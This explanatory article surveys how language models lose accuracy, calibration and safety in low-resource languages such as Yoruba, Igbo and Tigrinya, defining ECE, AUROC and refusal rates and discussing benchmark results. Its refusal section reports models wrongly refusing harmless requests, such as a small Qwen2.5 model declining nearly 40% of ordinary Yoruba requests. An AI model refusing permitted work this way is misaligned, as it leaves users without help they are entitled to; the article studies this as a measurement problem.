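# Accuracy, calibration and safety of language models in low-resource languages

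## What is a low-resource language, and how are accuracy, calibration and safety measured?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text and then produces text in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies offer them in a hundred or more languages. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training a model. English accounts for about two fifths of the pages in a widely used web archive, while Tigrinya, which has some ten million speakers in Ethiopia and Eritrea, accounts for about 0.001%.

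Models tend to do worse in low-resource languages. They answer fewer questions correctly, their confidence in an answer is a poorer guide to whether it is right, and they refuse fewer harmful requests. Studies of these problems often use different languages, models and measures, so comparing their results requires some shared definitions.

### Resource tiers

The archive is Common Crawl, which a non-profit of the same name builds by repeatedly crawling the web. Software labels the language of each page, and researchers use each language's share of the pages as its resource level. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), an early test of ChatGPT across 37 languages, classes languages with more than 1% of pages as high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource, with an extra "extremely low" tier below 0.01%. Later work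 often keeps the 1% and 0.1% cut-offs but drops the extra tier. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) does this, and its low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

The shares below come from a 2026 crawl, as listed in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026).

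| Tier by share | Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 1%) | English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| High | German | 135 | 5.98 |
| High | Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 |
| Medium (0.1–1%) | Korean | 80 | 0.84 |
| Medium | Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Medium | Thai | 70 | 0.37 |
| Low (under 0.1%) | Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Low | Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Low | Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
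| Low | Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001 |

The number of speakers has little to do with whether a language is low-resource. Tamil has more than two hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic but a similar share of the web. Tagalog ranks low because the Philippine internet is largely in English. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) makes the same point by comparing Tamil, which is low-resource, with Italian, which is high-resource but has about 20 million fewer speakers.

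Languages near a cut-off can be classified differently over time and from one list to another. Indonesian had a web share of 0.80% in the table of Lai and colleagues and has since moved into the top tier. Bengali, at 0.093% in that table, is medium-resource in one list in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) and low-resource in another, which covers the languages of a separate set of harmful questions. Some researchers use a single cut-off of 0.1%, which makes Korean and Danish high-resource. Others ignore web share. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on automated analysis of non-English content, sorts languages by the datasets available for them, which places Arabic near the top with French and German. An average "for high-resource languages" can therefore cover rather different languages in different studies.

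People outside a company usually don't know what data its model was trained on. Researchers use a language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy for its share of the training data, as Aziz and colleagues acknowledge, but the two can differ greatly. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) reproduces two published training mixes. English makes up 89.70% of the mix for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. German is second at 0.17%, about a thirty-fifth of its share of the web. By the 1% rule, English is Llama 2's only high-resource language. English makes up about 78% of the mix for Google's PaLM. Laboratories also treat particular languages differently. Burkert and colleagues note that some exclude a low-resource language entirely while others invest in it.

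Estimates of a language's share of Common Crawl contain errors. The software that labels the pages can identify 160 languages, and Vaughan (2025), in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, lists several that it cannot, including Sardinian, Buginese and Chokwe. It probably also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. The Common Crawl foundation has since helped to build *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language detection on web text that covers 109 languages. A page count also doesn't measure quality. According to *Lost in Translation*, web text in less-resourced languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, and it comes from a narrower set of sources. Two languages with the same share may therefore give a model very different amounts of usable text.

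Filtering training data does not seem to correct the imbalance between languages. FineWeb2, a dataset that excludes English, contains over 4 billion documents. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), 13.3% of them are in Russian and less than 0.5% are in all African languages combined.

### From web text to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually followed a little more likely next time. It repeats this step over a very large collection of text. Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, was pre-trained on 36 trillion pieces in 119 languages. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue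 a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous ones. When English dominates the collection, most of the adjustments improve the model's predictions of English. Its ability in Yoruba has to come from the few adjustments made on Yoruba text and from whatever carries over from other languages.

The pieces are called tokens, and cutting text into them is called tokenisation. Before pre-training, developers build a fixed vocabulary of tokens by joining character sequences that are frequent in sample text. A common English word typically becomes a single token, but a word from a language with little text in the sample breaks into many, sometimes into single characters or parts of characters. The same sentence then takes more tokens, costs more to process and uses up more of the limited text the model can handle at once. There may be very little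 text for building a better vocabulary. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025), which proposes vocabularies aligned across languages, reports that Wikipedia has 10.7 gigabytes of text in English, 54.4 megabytes in Swahili and 1.1 megabytes in Tigrinya.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Lai and colleagues describe it for ChatGPT, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on these. People then rank several of the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers teach refusal largely during post-training, using examples of harmful requests paired with the responses they want. Much of the post-training material may be in English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of calibration in over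 100 languages, describes the post-training of Meta's Llama 3 as primarily English-focused. Such a model's refusals in Khmer would depend heavily on what carries over from English.

### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Comparing it between languages makes sense only if the questions are about equally hard, so researchers prefer parallel items, which are the same questions in each language. The benchmark by Burkert and colleagues includes both parallel and non-parallel tests. Its translation task uses the same 100 English sentences for every target language, so scores are comparable. For its grammar task, linguists wrote separate sentences for each language and kept the hardest, so a lower score in Finnish than in Czech may only mean that the Finnish sentences were harder. Even parallel items can differ in difficulty, because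 a translator can unintentionally make a question easier or harder.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can directly read the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. Open-ended answers have no such obvious number, so researchers may ask the model to state its confidence in words or on a scale, ask it afterwards whether the answer is true, or compute a figure from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

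Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, define it as an equality: among all cases in which a model gives a label the probability *q*, that label should be correct a fraction *q* of the time. Answers held with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *n* answers into *M* groups, called bins, by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its size:

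$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, $|B_m|$ is their number, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English, each with 80% confidence, and gets 80 right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0. The model then answers the same questions in another language, again with 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. The ECE is now |60 − 80| = 20 points because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same.

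Because the formula takes absolute distances, it would give the same 20 points to a model with 80% confidence and 100% accuracy, whose fault is too little confidence. Overconfidence growth keeps the direction. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, who tested 25 models built to choose among fixed options, compute it on parallel items as

$$\text{overconfidence growth}=\Delta\mathrm{Conf}-\Delta\mathrm{Acc},$$

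where each Δ is the value in the other language minus the value in English. In the example it is 0 − (−20) = +20 points. Had confidence dropped to 60% along with accuracy, it would have been zero. The measure tracks a change and has nothing to say about the starting level, which can mislead. A model with 70% confidence and 80% accuracy in English, and 60% for both in Swahili, shows growth of +10 points although its calibration in Swahili is perfect.

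ECE figures from different studies are rarely exactly comparable. Du and colleagues use 15 bins, for example, while Zhou and colleagues use 10. How results are pooled matters more than the number of bins. When Du and colleagues calculate ECE separately for each type of task and average the results, they get 7.2% in English and 9.8% in Thai. When they pool each language's questions, the figure across languages is only 4.1%, probably in part because overconfidence on one task offsets underconfidence on another. ECE also depends on how confidence is obtained. Zhou and colleagues applied four methods to Llama 3 on one set of open-ended English questions and got ECEs from 10.6% to 26.9%. Comparing languages within a study, with the method fixed, is therefore much more reliable than comparing ECE levels between studies.

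### What a low calibration error can hide

Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and gives each guess 25% confidence. Over many questions, it gets a quarter right. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0, but the confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust because it is the same for all of them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this missing quality, called discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The guessing model and the well-calibrated English model from the earlier example, which had 80% confidence on every question, both produce only ties, so they score 50%, the same as chance. If the English model instead gave 100% confidence to 50 answers, all of them right, and 60% to the other 50,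 of which 30 were right, it would still have 80 right answers and an ECE of 0. Its AUROC would rise to about 81%, and a user could accept the first 50 answers and check the rest.

A real model can also have a low ECE while doing little better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the same multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. In Yoruba, its ECE was 8.2%, lower than in any other language except English and far below the non-English average of 23.1%. But its accuracy in Yoruba was only 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its AUROC was 58%, compared with 80% in English.

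### Refusal and safety

Safety here means declining harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It is measured by the harmful-refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the harmless-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly declines. A model that refused every request would score 100% on both, but it would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones no better than a model that refused nothing. Aziz and colleagues therefore also report the harmful-refusal rate minus the harmless-refusal rate, which is zero for both of these models and 100 percentage points for an ideal one.

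Their results for a small Qwen2.5 model show why refusals of harmless requests must also be measured. In English, the model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a difference of 3.7 points. Of the six low-resource languages, Yoruba had the highest refusal rate for harmful requests, so that rate alone might suggest the model was safest there. In Burmese, the model refused only 29.5% of harmful requests, but the difference was 21.1 points because it refused far fewer harmless ones.

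Refusal rates also depend on who decides what counts as a refusal. Aziz and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to label the answers. People checked 600 of the labels in the low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the model had labelled an answer a refusal and the human checker had not, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful an answer would be to someone who meant harm. A model that writes a language badly may comply with a dangerous request but produce something too garbled to follow.

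Under these definitions, accuracy, calibration and safety can change independently. A model could lose 20 points of accuracy in Swahili, yet lower its confidence by the same amount and refuse the same requests as in English. Do all three in fact fall together, in the same models and the same languages? If so, is there a single cause, such as too little training data, English-centred post-training, or a failure to use information the model already holds?

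## How much accuracy do models lose in low-resource languages?

The strongest commercial models now answer exam questions almost as well in most large languages as in English, but they still do clearly worse in several African languages. When Anthropic compared leading models in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 8 percentage points lower in its weakest language than in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16 points lower. Smaller models that anyone can download lose far more, often over 30 points. Some of the loss may come from the tests, because many multilingual tests are translated from English.

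### Exam questions in 42 languages

Much of the evidence comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Global-MMLU offers the same questions in 42 languages, including English. Some questions mainly require recalling a fact and others require several steps of reasoning, and a score combines the two.

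Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Global-MMLU for Sonnet 4.6's system card, the test report released with the model. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which is in percentage points.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
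| Average of 15 high-resource languages | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Average of 14 mid-resource languages | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Average of 12 low-resource languages | 83.8 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Nepali | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Swahili | 87.0 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Amharic | 86.7 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
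| Chichewa | 78.8 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Igbo | 76.7 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 85.3 |
| Largest gap to English | 16.2 | 13.2 | 8.2 | 10.7 |

Accuracy barely changes between the high and middle tiers, then drops by 3 to 6 points in the low tier. Accuracy also varies widely within the low tier. Sonnet 4.6 is 3.8 points worse in Nepali than in English but 16.2 points worse in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. It gets about 7 in 100 questions wrong in English and 23 in 100 in Igbo.

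A model's English score is a poor guide to its Igbo score, so someone who used an English ranking to choose a model for Igbo speakers could easily pick the wrong one. Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.8 points in English but trails it by 4.5 in Igbo. Gemini 3 Pro leads Sonnet 4.6 by 1.5 points in English and by 11.4 in Igbo.

Anthropic's tiers don't follow the web-share cut-offs. For example, Anthropic counts Filipino, the standardised form of Tagalog, as mid-resource, although Tagalog is low-resource by web share. Moving such languages into the low tier would probably raise that tier's average, because the middle tier scores well.

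The models also ran under different settings. All of them could write out some reasoning before answering, but on a sample of English questions Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 tokens per question, Sonnet 4.6 used 246 and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. More reasoning doesn't explain the whole ranking, because GPT-5.2 Pro used the fewest tokens and still scored higher than both Claude models in the low tier. But Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU with reasoning at its maximum than with reasoning switched off, so a company that turns reasoning off to save money should expect lower accuracy than the table shows. Anthropic doesn't report how this difference varies by language.

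### Has the gap narrowed?

The average accuracy gap between English and other languages shrank from 5.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.4 with Sonnet 4.6, and the largest gap shrank from 19.9 to 16.2. English accuracy stayed at about 93%, so the gaps shrank because accuracy generally rose in other languages. It rose by 7.1 points in Yoruba but fell by 1.2 in Igbo. Some of the change may reflect different settings, because Anthropic limited Sonnet 4.5 to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and ran Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort.

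Newer models score higher still. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the average over the 42 languages is 94.0%, compared with 90.1% for Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic gives no breakdown by language for Fable 5.1, but the average does limit what the breakdown could be. If English and the 29 high- and mid-resource languages averaged 95%, then the 12 low-resource languages must have averaged

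$$\frac{42\times 94.0-30\times 95}{12}=91.5\%,$$

which is 6 points above the figure for Opus 4.6. The gap between the two groups would then be 3.5 points, down from 6.5. For the gap not to have narrowed at all, the 30 better-resourced languages would have to average almost 96%, well above any model's English score in February. So the gap has probably narrowed, although nobody can tell from an average whether Igbo has kept up with Nepali.

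Differences of a few tenths of a point between these averages mean little. Anthropic reported 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and 93.6% in September for Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights. Each figure comes from a single run. Progress has been much slower in Anthropic's mid-sized models. Sonnet 5 averages 89.0%, only 0.3 points more than Sonnet 4.6.

It is harder to say how much has changed since 2024. Anthropic first reported the gap between English and low-resource languages in the system card for Sonnet 4.6, so its cards have no comparable figures going back to 2024. In Yoruba, Llama 3, a 2024 model, did barely better than guessing on the exam questions used by Zhou and colleagues, while the four models in the table score between 80% and 86%. The comparison is loose because these are different classes of model, but the difference is large enough that at least some of it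 is probably real progress.

Companies' general statements about language support can be more optimistic than their test results. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a developer guide covering Claude 3.5 to Claude 4 models, describes relative performance as consistent across widely spoken and lower-resource languages. That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later results for Sonnet 4.6, which lost an average of 1.9 points in high-resource languages and 9.1 in low-resource ones.

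### How translation can distort a score

A mistranslated question can make a model look worse than it is. A translator may choose the wrong technical term, or use the same word for two of the options, so that no answer is clearly right. Suppose that a share *b* of the questions become unanswerable, that the model guesses among four options on these, and that it would otherwise have accuracy *a*. Its score then falls by

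$$b\,(a-0.25).$$

If translation errors spoil 5% of questions, a model with 93% accuracy loses 3.4 points. That is nearly the whole gap between English and Nepali for Sonnet 4.6, so translation errors could explain most of a gap this size.

Bad translation alone can't explain the gap in Igbo. Gemini 3 Pro answered the same Igbo translations and lost only 6.3 points compared with English, while Sonnet 4.6 lost 16. Unless Gemini is better at Igbo than at English, bad translation can hardly account for more than about 6 points of Sonnet's loss. The other 10 or so must come mainly from Sonnet itself. Du and colleagues also included a translation control.

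Even when the translation is accurate, the questions are still about the places their writers had in mind, so a test in Yoruba can include questions about American constitutional law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), who built Global-MMLU, had people label a sample of the original MMLU questions and found that 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge. Among questions requiring geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

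The researchers had professional translators and volunteers check and improve the translations in some of the languages. They also labelled each question as culturally sensitive or culturally neutral, so that the two groups could be scored separately. Model rankings changed depending on which questions were counted. But labelling doesn't add questions about countries such as Nigeria or Nepal, and a score on the full set still depends partly on Western knowledge.

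Global-MMLU scores may make low-resource performance look better than it is for many users. A model trained on a great deal of English has probably learned a lot about American law, so to answer a question about it in Yoruba, the model only has to interpret the question and use what it learned from English text. Models sometimes fail at this too, giving a fact correctly in one language but not in another. There may be much less English text about Nigerian law, so someone in Lagos asking in Yoruba about a local tenancy dispute could get worse answers than the Global-MMLU score for Yoruba suggests.

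### Tests written in the language

Tests built from local exams or written by native speakers avoid most of these problems, but their questions differ between languages, which makes the languages harder to compare. INCLUDE, a benchmark in 44 languages, takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The lower score on INCLUDE could reflect weaker regional knowledge, harder questions or a different mix of languages.

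MILU, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. In Anthropic's February tests, two models scored less than five points lower in any of the Indian languages than in English. Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.7% in English, 88.8% in Tamil and 87.0% in Malayalam, its weakest language. Gemini 3 Pro did better in every language and lost at most 3.8 points relative to English. Tamil is low-resource by web share, so little web text does not always mean a large loss. The scores also partly reflect the questions, since Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in Hindi (92.8%) than in English but probably does not know Hindi better.

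Smaller models lose much more accuracy. *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence* (Galyukshev and Alimova, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on TUMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions written by native speakers of Turkic languages. The models averaged 41.0% across eight Turkic languages, some tested in two scripts, compared with 75.7% in English and 66.2% in Russian. Guessing would give 25%. The table gives results for four of the models, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

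| Language | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.8 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Russian | 90.9 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Turkish | 85.7 | 75.9 | 70.6 | 48.2 |
| Tatar | 78.3 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 41.5 |
| Kazakh, Cyrillic script | 76.4 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 43.3 |
| Kazakh, Latin script | 67.6 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 24.8 |
| Karakalpak | 60.0 | 56.2 | 41.2 | 24.6 |

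Qwen3.5-35B matches the commercial models in English, but its score is 34 points lower in Karakalpak, which is spoken mainly in western Uzbekistan. Part of this gap may come from the questions rather than the language, because the English questions come from Global-MMLU and the Karakalpak ones from TUMLU. Turkish is a fairer baseline because its questions also come from TUMLU, and the model scores 26 points lower in Karakalpak than in Turkish. This comparison is still rough, because Karakalpak has only 240 questions in five subjects, while Turkish has 945 in nine. With so few questions, chance alone could move the Karakalpak score by about 6 points either way.

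The two Kazakh rows give a cleaner comparison because they have the same questions in the same language and differ only in alphabet. Nine of the 11 models scored higher in Cyrillic. The average advantage for Cyrillic across all 11 was 7.6 points, and for Llama-3.3-70B it was 18.5. Neither mistranslation nor unfamiliar local facts can explain this difference. A model can evidently know the answer to a question in Kazakh and still get it wrong because the text is in a less familiar script.

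Scoring rules can affect measured accuracy as much as the questions do. Galyukshev and Alimova asked for each answer in a fixed format within 512 tokens, and counted any reply they couldn't read as wrong. Gemma-2-9B scored 9.9% in Tatar, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because more than 60% of its replies were unreadable, many of them cut off. Roughly a quarter of its readable replies were right, about what guessing would produce. Anthropic instead excluded the small fraction of replies in an invalid format. For weaker models in low-resource languages, the choice of rule could change a score by many points. Counting unreadable replies as wrong is closer to what a user experiences, but excluding them gives a better idea of what the model knows.

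### Reasoning and reading

Global-MMLU can't show whether a model fails in Igbo because it lacks a fact or because it reasons less well. MMLU-ProX, by Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), puts more weight on reasoning. It starts from a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so random guessing gets only about 10% right. Language models translated the questions into 28 other languages and experts reviewed the translations, giving 11,829 parallel items in each language. Xuan and colleagues also found that accuracy declined markedly in low-resource languages. But the questions still require specialist knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't isolate reasoning.

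Reading is easier to separate from recall, because researchers can give the model a text that contains the answer. If the model still answers wrongly, missing knowledge is not the reason. Thoresen and Smart (2026) did this in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, using their benchmark MultiWikiQHalluA. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Thoresen and Smart studied the kind that departs from a supplied text or contradicts itself, as when a summary gives a date that isn't in the original.

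Their questions come with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers word for word. To create examples of hallucinations, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers by changing facts, dates or numbers, mostly in subtle ways, and mark the words it had changed. This produced 5,000 false answers in each language. They then trained a small classifier for each language on true and false answers to detect hallucinations automatically by labelling every token as supported or unsupported by the article. They made false answers in 215 languages and classifiers for 30, but have published model results for only four languages. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the classifier labelled at least one token as unsupported.

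| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Cogito-Qwen-32B | Cogito-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| German | 17 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Danish | 52 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Icelandic | 60 | 26 | 27 | 18 | 19 |

Icelandic is the only low-resource language of the four, and every model does worst in it. Larger models do much better than the smallest one, but Qwen3-14B has the lowest rate in German, ahead of models two and five times as large. Even the two largest models have a flagged token in nearly one in five Icelandic answers, despite being given the correct answer.

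The true Icelandic rates may be lower. Thoresen and Smart warn that the classifier may wrongly flag sound answers, especially in languages where its training examples are poorer. It labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German, but they don't report its accuracy in Icelandic. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of sound Icelandic answers and correctly flagged every bad one, the true rate for Cogito-Llama-70B would be about 10% instead of 19%. That would still be at least three times its rate in English. Comparisons between models within Icelandic are more reliable, because the same classifier judged all of them.

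Tokenisation could also inflate the difference. An Icelandic word tends to break into more tokens than an English one, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. Thoresen and Smart raise this problem for the share of tokens flagged, but it may affect the percentages in the table more, because one false alarm is enough to count a whole answer as hallucinated. For Cogito-Llama-70B, the share of tokens flagged is also higher in Icelandic (15%) than in English (2%). Checking the classifier against a larger set of answers labelled by Icelandic speakers would show how much of the gap is real.

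## Does a model's confidence fall when its accuracy does?

A model's confidence usually falls when its accuracy does, but rarely by the same amount. Some models stay far too confident outside English, others become too cautious, and the same model can do either depending on the task. A more consistent problem in low-resource languages is that models tend to give right and wrong answers similar confidence, which makes their confidence less useful even when it matches their accuracy on average.

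Early studies covered older models or only a few languages. Ahuja and colleagues found in 2022 that mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that predate chatbots, were poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili. Yang, Dan and colleagues reported in 2023 that multilingual question-answering models were miscalibrated in languages other than English. *MlingConf* (2024) compared five languages and found that confidence was most reliable in English for general questions, but more reliable in the local language for questions about local matters.

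### Eight model families in 15 languages

Zhou and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing eight model families, in versions with 7 to 14 billion weights, on MMMLU, a human-translated version of MMLU in 15 languages. They used 1,000 questions per language, showed the model eight solved examples in that language first, and recorded the probability it assigned to the option it chose. The figures below are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

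| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | ECE gap | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 18.5 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 17.1 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 10.3 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 6.6 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 6.1 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 5.5 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
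| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | −1.4 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

Seven of the eight model families have a higher ECE outside English, but the gap ranges from under 2 points to over 18. Olmo 3 is the exception, mainly because its calibration in English is so poor. AUROC falls in every family, by 6 to 16 points. Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions to see how much chance could affect these results. The 95% ranges for English and the other languages did not overlap for ECE in five families, and for AUROC in all but Olmo 3.

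A model can have a small gap and still be poorly calibrated. Aya's gap is a third of Llama 3's, but its ECE in English is more than four times as high. Qwen3 has both a small gap and the lowest ECE outside English.

### How large is the gap really?

Some of these ECEs seem too high to come from the standard formula. Count each right answer as 100% and each wrong one as 0%. The ECE can't exceed the average distance between the answers' confidence and these values, because averaging within bins can only cancel distances out. In Chinese, Llama 3 got 23.1% of questions right, with an average confidence of 22.2% on its right answers and 23.6% on its wrong ones. The highest possible ECE is therefore

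$$0.231\times(100-22.2)+0.769\times 23.6=36.1\%,$$

but Zhou and colleagues report 41.9%.

The ECE calculation may have given all ten bins equal weight instead of weighting them by size. A model that got every question wrong would then have an ECE of about 50%, however low its typical confidence, as long as every bin contained at least one answer. The most extreme results fit this explanation. Mistral got 0.1% of questions right in Bengali and had an ECE of 49.7%, and DeepSeek got 1.1% right in Korean and had an ECE of 49.1%. With equal weights, a few unusually confident wrong answers could add many points to a language's ECE.

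These accuracies are also below the 25% that guessing among four options would give, probably because the models' top choice was often not one of the option letters. Some of the error outside English may therefore come from trouble with the answer format.

There is probably still a real gap. AUROC doesn't depend on bins, and it falls in every family. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on Belebele, a set of four-option reading questions in 122 language varieties, and the ECEs from that test are consistent with the standard formula. Llama 3's ECE there is 4.0% in English and averages 10.9% over all the languages, a gap of about 7 points, compared with 18.5 on MMMLU.

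### Why Yoruba looks well calibrated

ECE hardly differs between low-resource languages and other non-English ones. On MMMLU, Llama 3's average ECE is 23.0% in the languages that Zhou and colleagues class as low-resource and 21.7% in those they class as high-resource, or 23.8% excluding English. AUROC differs more, averaging 61.1% in the low-resource group and 67.4% in the high-resource group, or 65.8% excluding English.

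The low-resource group is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. In Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the three languages in the group with the least web text, Llama 3 has a lower average ECE (19.0%) and AUROC (59.2%). Judged by ECE alone, the model would seem more reliable in these three languages than in German or Japanese.

Its average confidence in each language helps to explain this. All figures are percentages.

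| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2 | 58.8 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Spanish | 52.0 | 46.1 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Japanese | 43.0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Bengali | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 33.8 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 30.3 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 28.7 |

From English to Swahili, accuracy drops by 29.0 points and confidence by 27.3, so overconfidence grows by only 1.7 points. In Yoruba, it grows by 4.4 points. In Japanese, overconfidence falls by 16.6 points because confidence drops by almost twice as much as accuracy.

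The more serious problem in the low-resource languages is that confidence differs little between right and wrong answers. Llama 3's confidence is 23.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in English, but only 3.9 points higher in Swahili and 2.8 in Yoruba. Accepting only the more confident Yoruba answers would therefore avoid few of the errors.

The low ECE in Yoruba therefore comes mostly from guessing with suitably low confidence. Pure guessing on 1,000 questions could produce an accuracy of 27.4%. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration in languages where accuracy is at or below chance.

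Llama 3's results on Belebele show the same pattern in more languages (again in percentages).

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 4.0 | 87.9 |
| Icelandic | 67.0 | 5.2 | 78.3 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 8.1 | 75.0 |
| Japanese | 66.5 | 29.9 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 65.5 | 14.5 | 73.4 |
| Igbo | 40.2 | 3.7 | 62.0 |
| Lao | 32.5 | 2.1 | 59.5 |
| Yoruba | 31.2 | 4.4 | 61.1 |
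| Tigrinya | 28.0 | 4.9 | 57.7 |
| Burmese | 0.8 | 72.5 | 7.2 |

Lao has the lowest ECE of any language in the test, about half that of English, although Llama 3 got only a third of the Lao questions right. Burmese has the highest ECE, because the model got almost nothing right but must have had an average confidence above 70%. Low accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence. Plentiful text doesn't guarantee a low ECE either. Japanese has nearly the same accuracy as Icelandic, but its ECE is almost six times as high. AUROC follows accuracy much more closely than ECE does, and it tends to rise with a language's share of web text.

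*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer et al., 2026) used a simulation to show how uninformative a well-calibrated score can be. The questions varied in difficulty, and half of all answers were right. A method that ignored the answer and used only the question's difficulty had an ECE of about 1% and an AUROC of 83%. So even a high AUROC may only mean that confidence is lower on hard questions. The paper then tested ten real methods on 11 models, in English only, and found that for most methods, confidence barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed.

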